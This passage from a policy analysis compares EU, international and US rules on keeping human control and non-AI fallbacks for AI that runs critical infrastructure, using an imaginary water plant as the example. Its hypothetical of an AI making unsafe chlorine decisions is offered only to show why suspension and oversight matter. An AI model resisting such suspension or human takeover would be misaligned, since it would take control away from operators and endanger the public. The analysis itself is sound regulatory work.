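The European Union's *Resilience of Critical Entities Directive* (2022) is mainly about keeping essential services running. Governments must impose its duties through national law, and they had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt those services. Each organisation must assess what could interrupt its service, including accidents, attacks and public health emergencies. It must then take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to prevent, limit and recover from interruptions, and describe those measures in a resilience plan. Banks, financial markets and digital infrastructure, which can include data centres, are exempt from these duties.

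The article on resilience measures mentions training, exercises and lists of staff who perform critical functions. It doesn't mention a stop control or require a person to supervise automation. The imaginary company could probably comply by having spare pumps, backup power, a repair contract and a plan for restoring the supply.

The continuity duties may also take effect before the AI Act's oversight duty. If a government identified the plant on the last permitted day and notified the company a month later, on 17 August 2026, the company would have to assess its risks by 17 May 2027 and have its measures in place from 17 June. The oversight duty would begin five and a half months after that.

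The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2026) come closer to requiring people who can take over, but they aren't binding. They say that operators of industrial equipment should provide manual overrides and define when a person must intervene. They encourage companies to keep the ability to work equipment by hand if an AI fails or someone tampers with it, and to test continuity plans at planned intervals. They also recommend automation as one way to prevent human error.

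The guidelines are more specific about equipment than about staff. They recommend that companies test backup power periodically and keep enough fuel to run it for at least 72 hours. The paragraph on manual operation doesn't specify how long staff should be able to sustain it.

### When continuity and oversight conflict

Suppose the operator sees chlorine readings that suggest the AI's recent decisions are dangerous. The AI Act would require the company to suspend the system. If nothing else can run the plant, suspending the AI will leave the town without water in four hours, which the directive is meant to prevent. Neither the Act's article on suspending AI nor the directive's article on resilience measures specifies which duty comes first.

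The two duties conflict less than they seem to, because the Act requires the company to stop using the AI, not to stop supplying water. A plant with simple local controls could turn off the AI and keep the water running. The European Commission also reminds companies that AI they use for resilience must still comply with the AI Act, and that drinking water must meet quality standards even during a disruption. Continuity is therefore a weak reason to let a suspect AI keep controlling the chlorine. A company with no fallback would face a real conflict between the two duties, caused by its own choice of design.

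In a pandemic, by contrast, the AI might be running the plant well while everyone assigned to oversee it was in hospital. The directive would favour keeping the water on. The AI Act's main articles on oversight make no exception for missing staff, so on a strict reading the company would have to find other qualified people or switch off a working system. The Commission suggests agreeing in advance to share staff with partner organisations, which would help if the partners' operators had trained on the plant and were not ill too.

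### American guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published joint advice on AI in operational technology. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that all actions under it are voluntary.

It goes further than the AI Act by advising owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A company that followed this advice would have the AI propose a new chlorine dose for the operator to approve, or at least require approval for any dose outside a narrow range.

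CISA and its partners also want owners to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and to negotiate contracts that let the operator disable AI features. Incident plans should include steps for bypassing or replacing a failed AI. At the water plant, a sensor independent of the AI could trigger a switch to a flow-driven doser whenever the chlorine reading left a safe range.

The fallback can be traditional automation, so a company could follow that part of the advice even if none of its staff could run the plant by hand. The guidance warns that operators may lose manual skills and recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses. But its training section sets no time limit for taking over and no schedule for drills.

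### What Montana removed from its law

In 2025, Montana legislators considered a much more demanding rule but deleted it. The deleted text, shown in Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt, and to review and test every year a policy that included a fallback for continuing operations and keeping control without the AI.

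Unlike the two EU laws, the deleted text dealt with continuity and stopping together. It would have required the water company to show each year that its fallback worked. But it did not define a reasonable time or specify whether staff had to run the plant during the test.

The final law, Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the company writes after it has started using the AI, with no deadline. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's or an international standard listed in the law as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for 42001. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that the original bill included the shutdown requirement and that legislators later removed it.

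Even the remaining duty is unclear in scope. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but the act's list of definitions doesn't explain that phrase, so a company could argue that adjusting a pump is not consequential.

The act could also make a stricter rule harder to introduce. State and local restrictions on the lawful use of computers must now be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The earlier bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the final act lists having a risk management policy instead. The examples are not exhaustive, so a city could still defend a rule requiring a stop switch, though the company's lawyers would certainly cite the deletion against it.

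### Other American rules

Later state laws on advanced AI have mostly regulated its developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither requires a waterworks to keep people who can run it without AI. At the federal level, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act funded research into manual backups but did not require anyone to install them. Nuclear reactors have their own federal rules on remote operation.

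Older water rules matter more for the imaginary plant. A 2018 federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, prepare an emergency plan, and review both every five years. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's 1999 guidelines for certifying operators, a certified operator should be available for every shift. These guidelines affect how much federal money states receive. An operator who can be contacted counts as available, so the one 80 km away would probably qualify.

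### What each rule would accept

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the water plant would need | Human control required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties for infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | A trained operator who can overrule the AI and halt it safely | Formal authority and a working stop control |
| EU resilience directive | Law, through national legislation | A risk assessment and a plan for maintaining or restoring supply | None specifically over the AI |
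| European Commission guidelines | Guidance | Manual overrides, equipment that works by hand and a tested continuity plan | A working stop control and some testing |
| CISA and partners | Guidance | Approval for most active control, and a fallback without AI | Formal authority and a working stop control, with training |
| Montana's act | Law | A written policy | None specifically |
| Montana's deleted text | Never became law | A way to disable the AI, and a fallback tested every year | A working stop control and a tested fallback |

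None of the laws in the table would show whether the company's staff could take over in time. Suppose the operator needs 20 minutes to decide that the AI is at fault, the technician takes an hour to arrive, and restarting the plant by hand takes three hours. The town would be without water for 20 minutes, even though the stop button worked. A drill would show the shortfall, and the company could fix it with a slightly larger tank or a technician who lived closer.

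A binding reliability standard, EOP-008, already requires American grid operators to plan for losing their main control centre and to rehearse the move to a backup every year. The plan must allow no more than two hours for the move, and the rehearsal must include at least two continuous hours of operation from the backup. Staff still have their usual software there, so the test doesn't show that they could manage without automation. But regulators could use the same approach for AI by limiting how long staff can take to switch to working without it, requiring them to work that way for a fixed period, and asking for the results.
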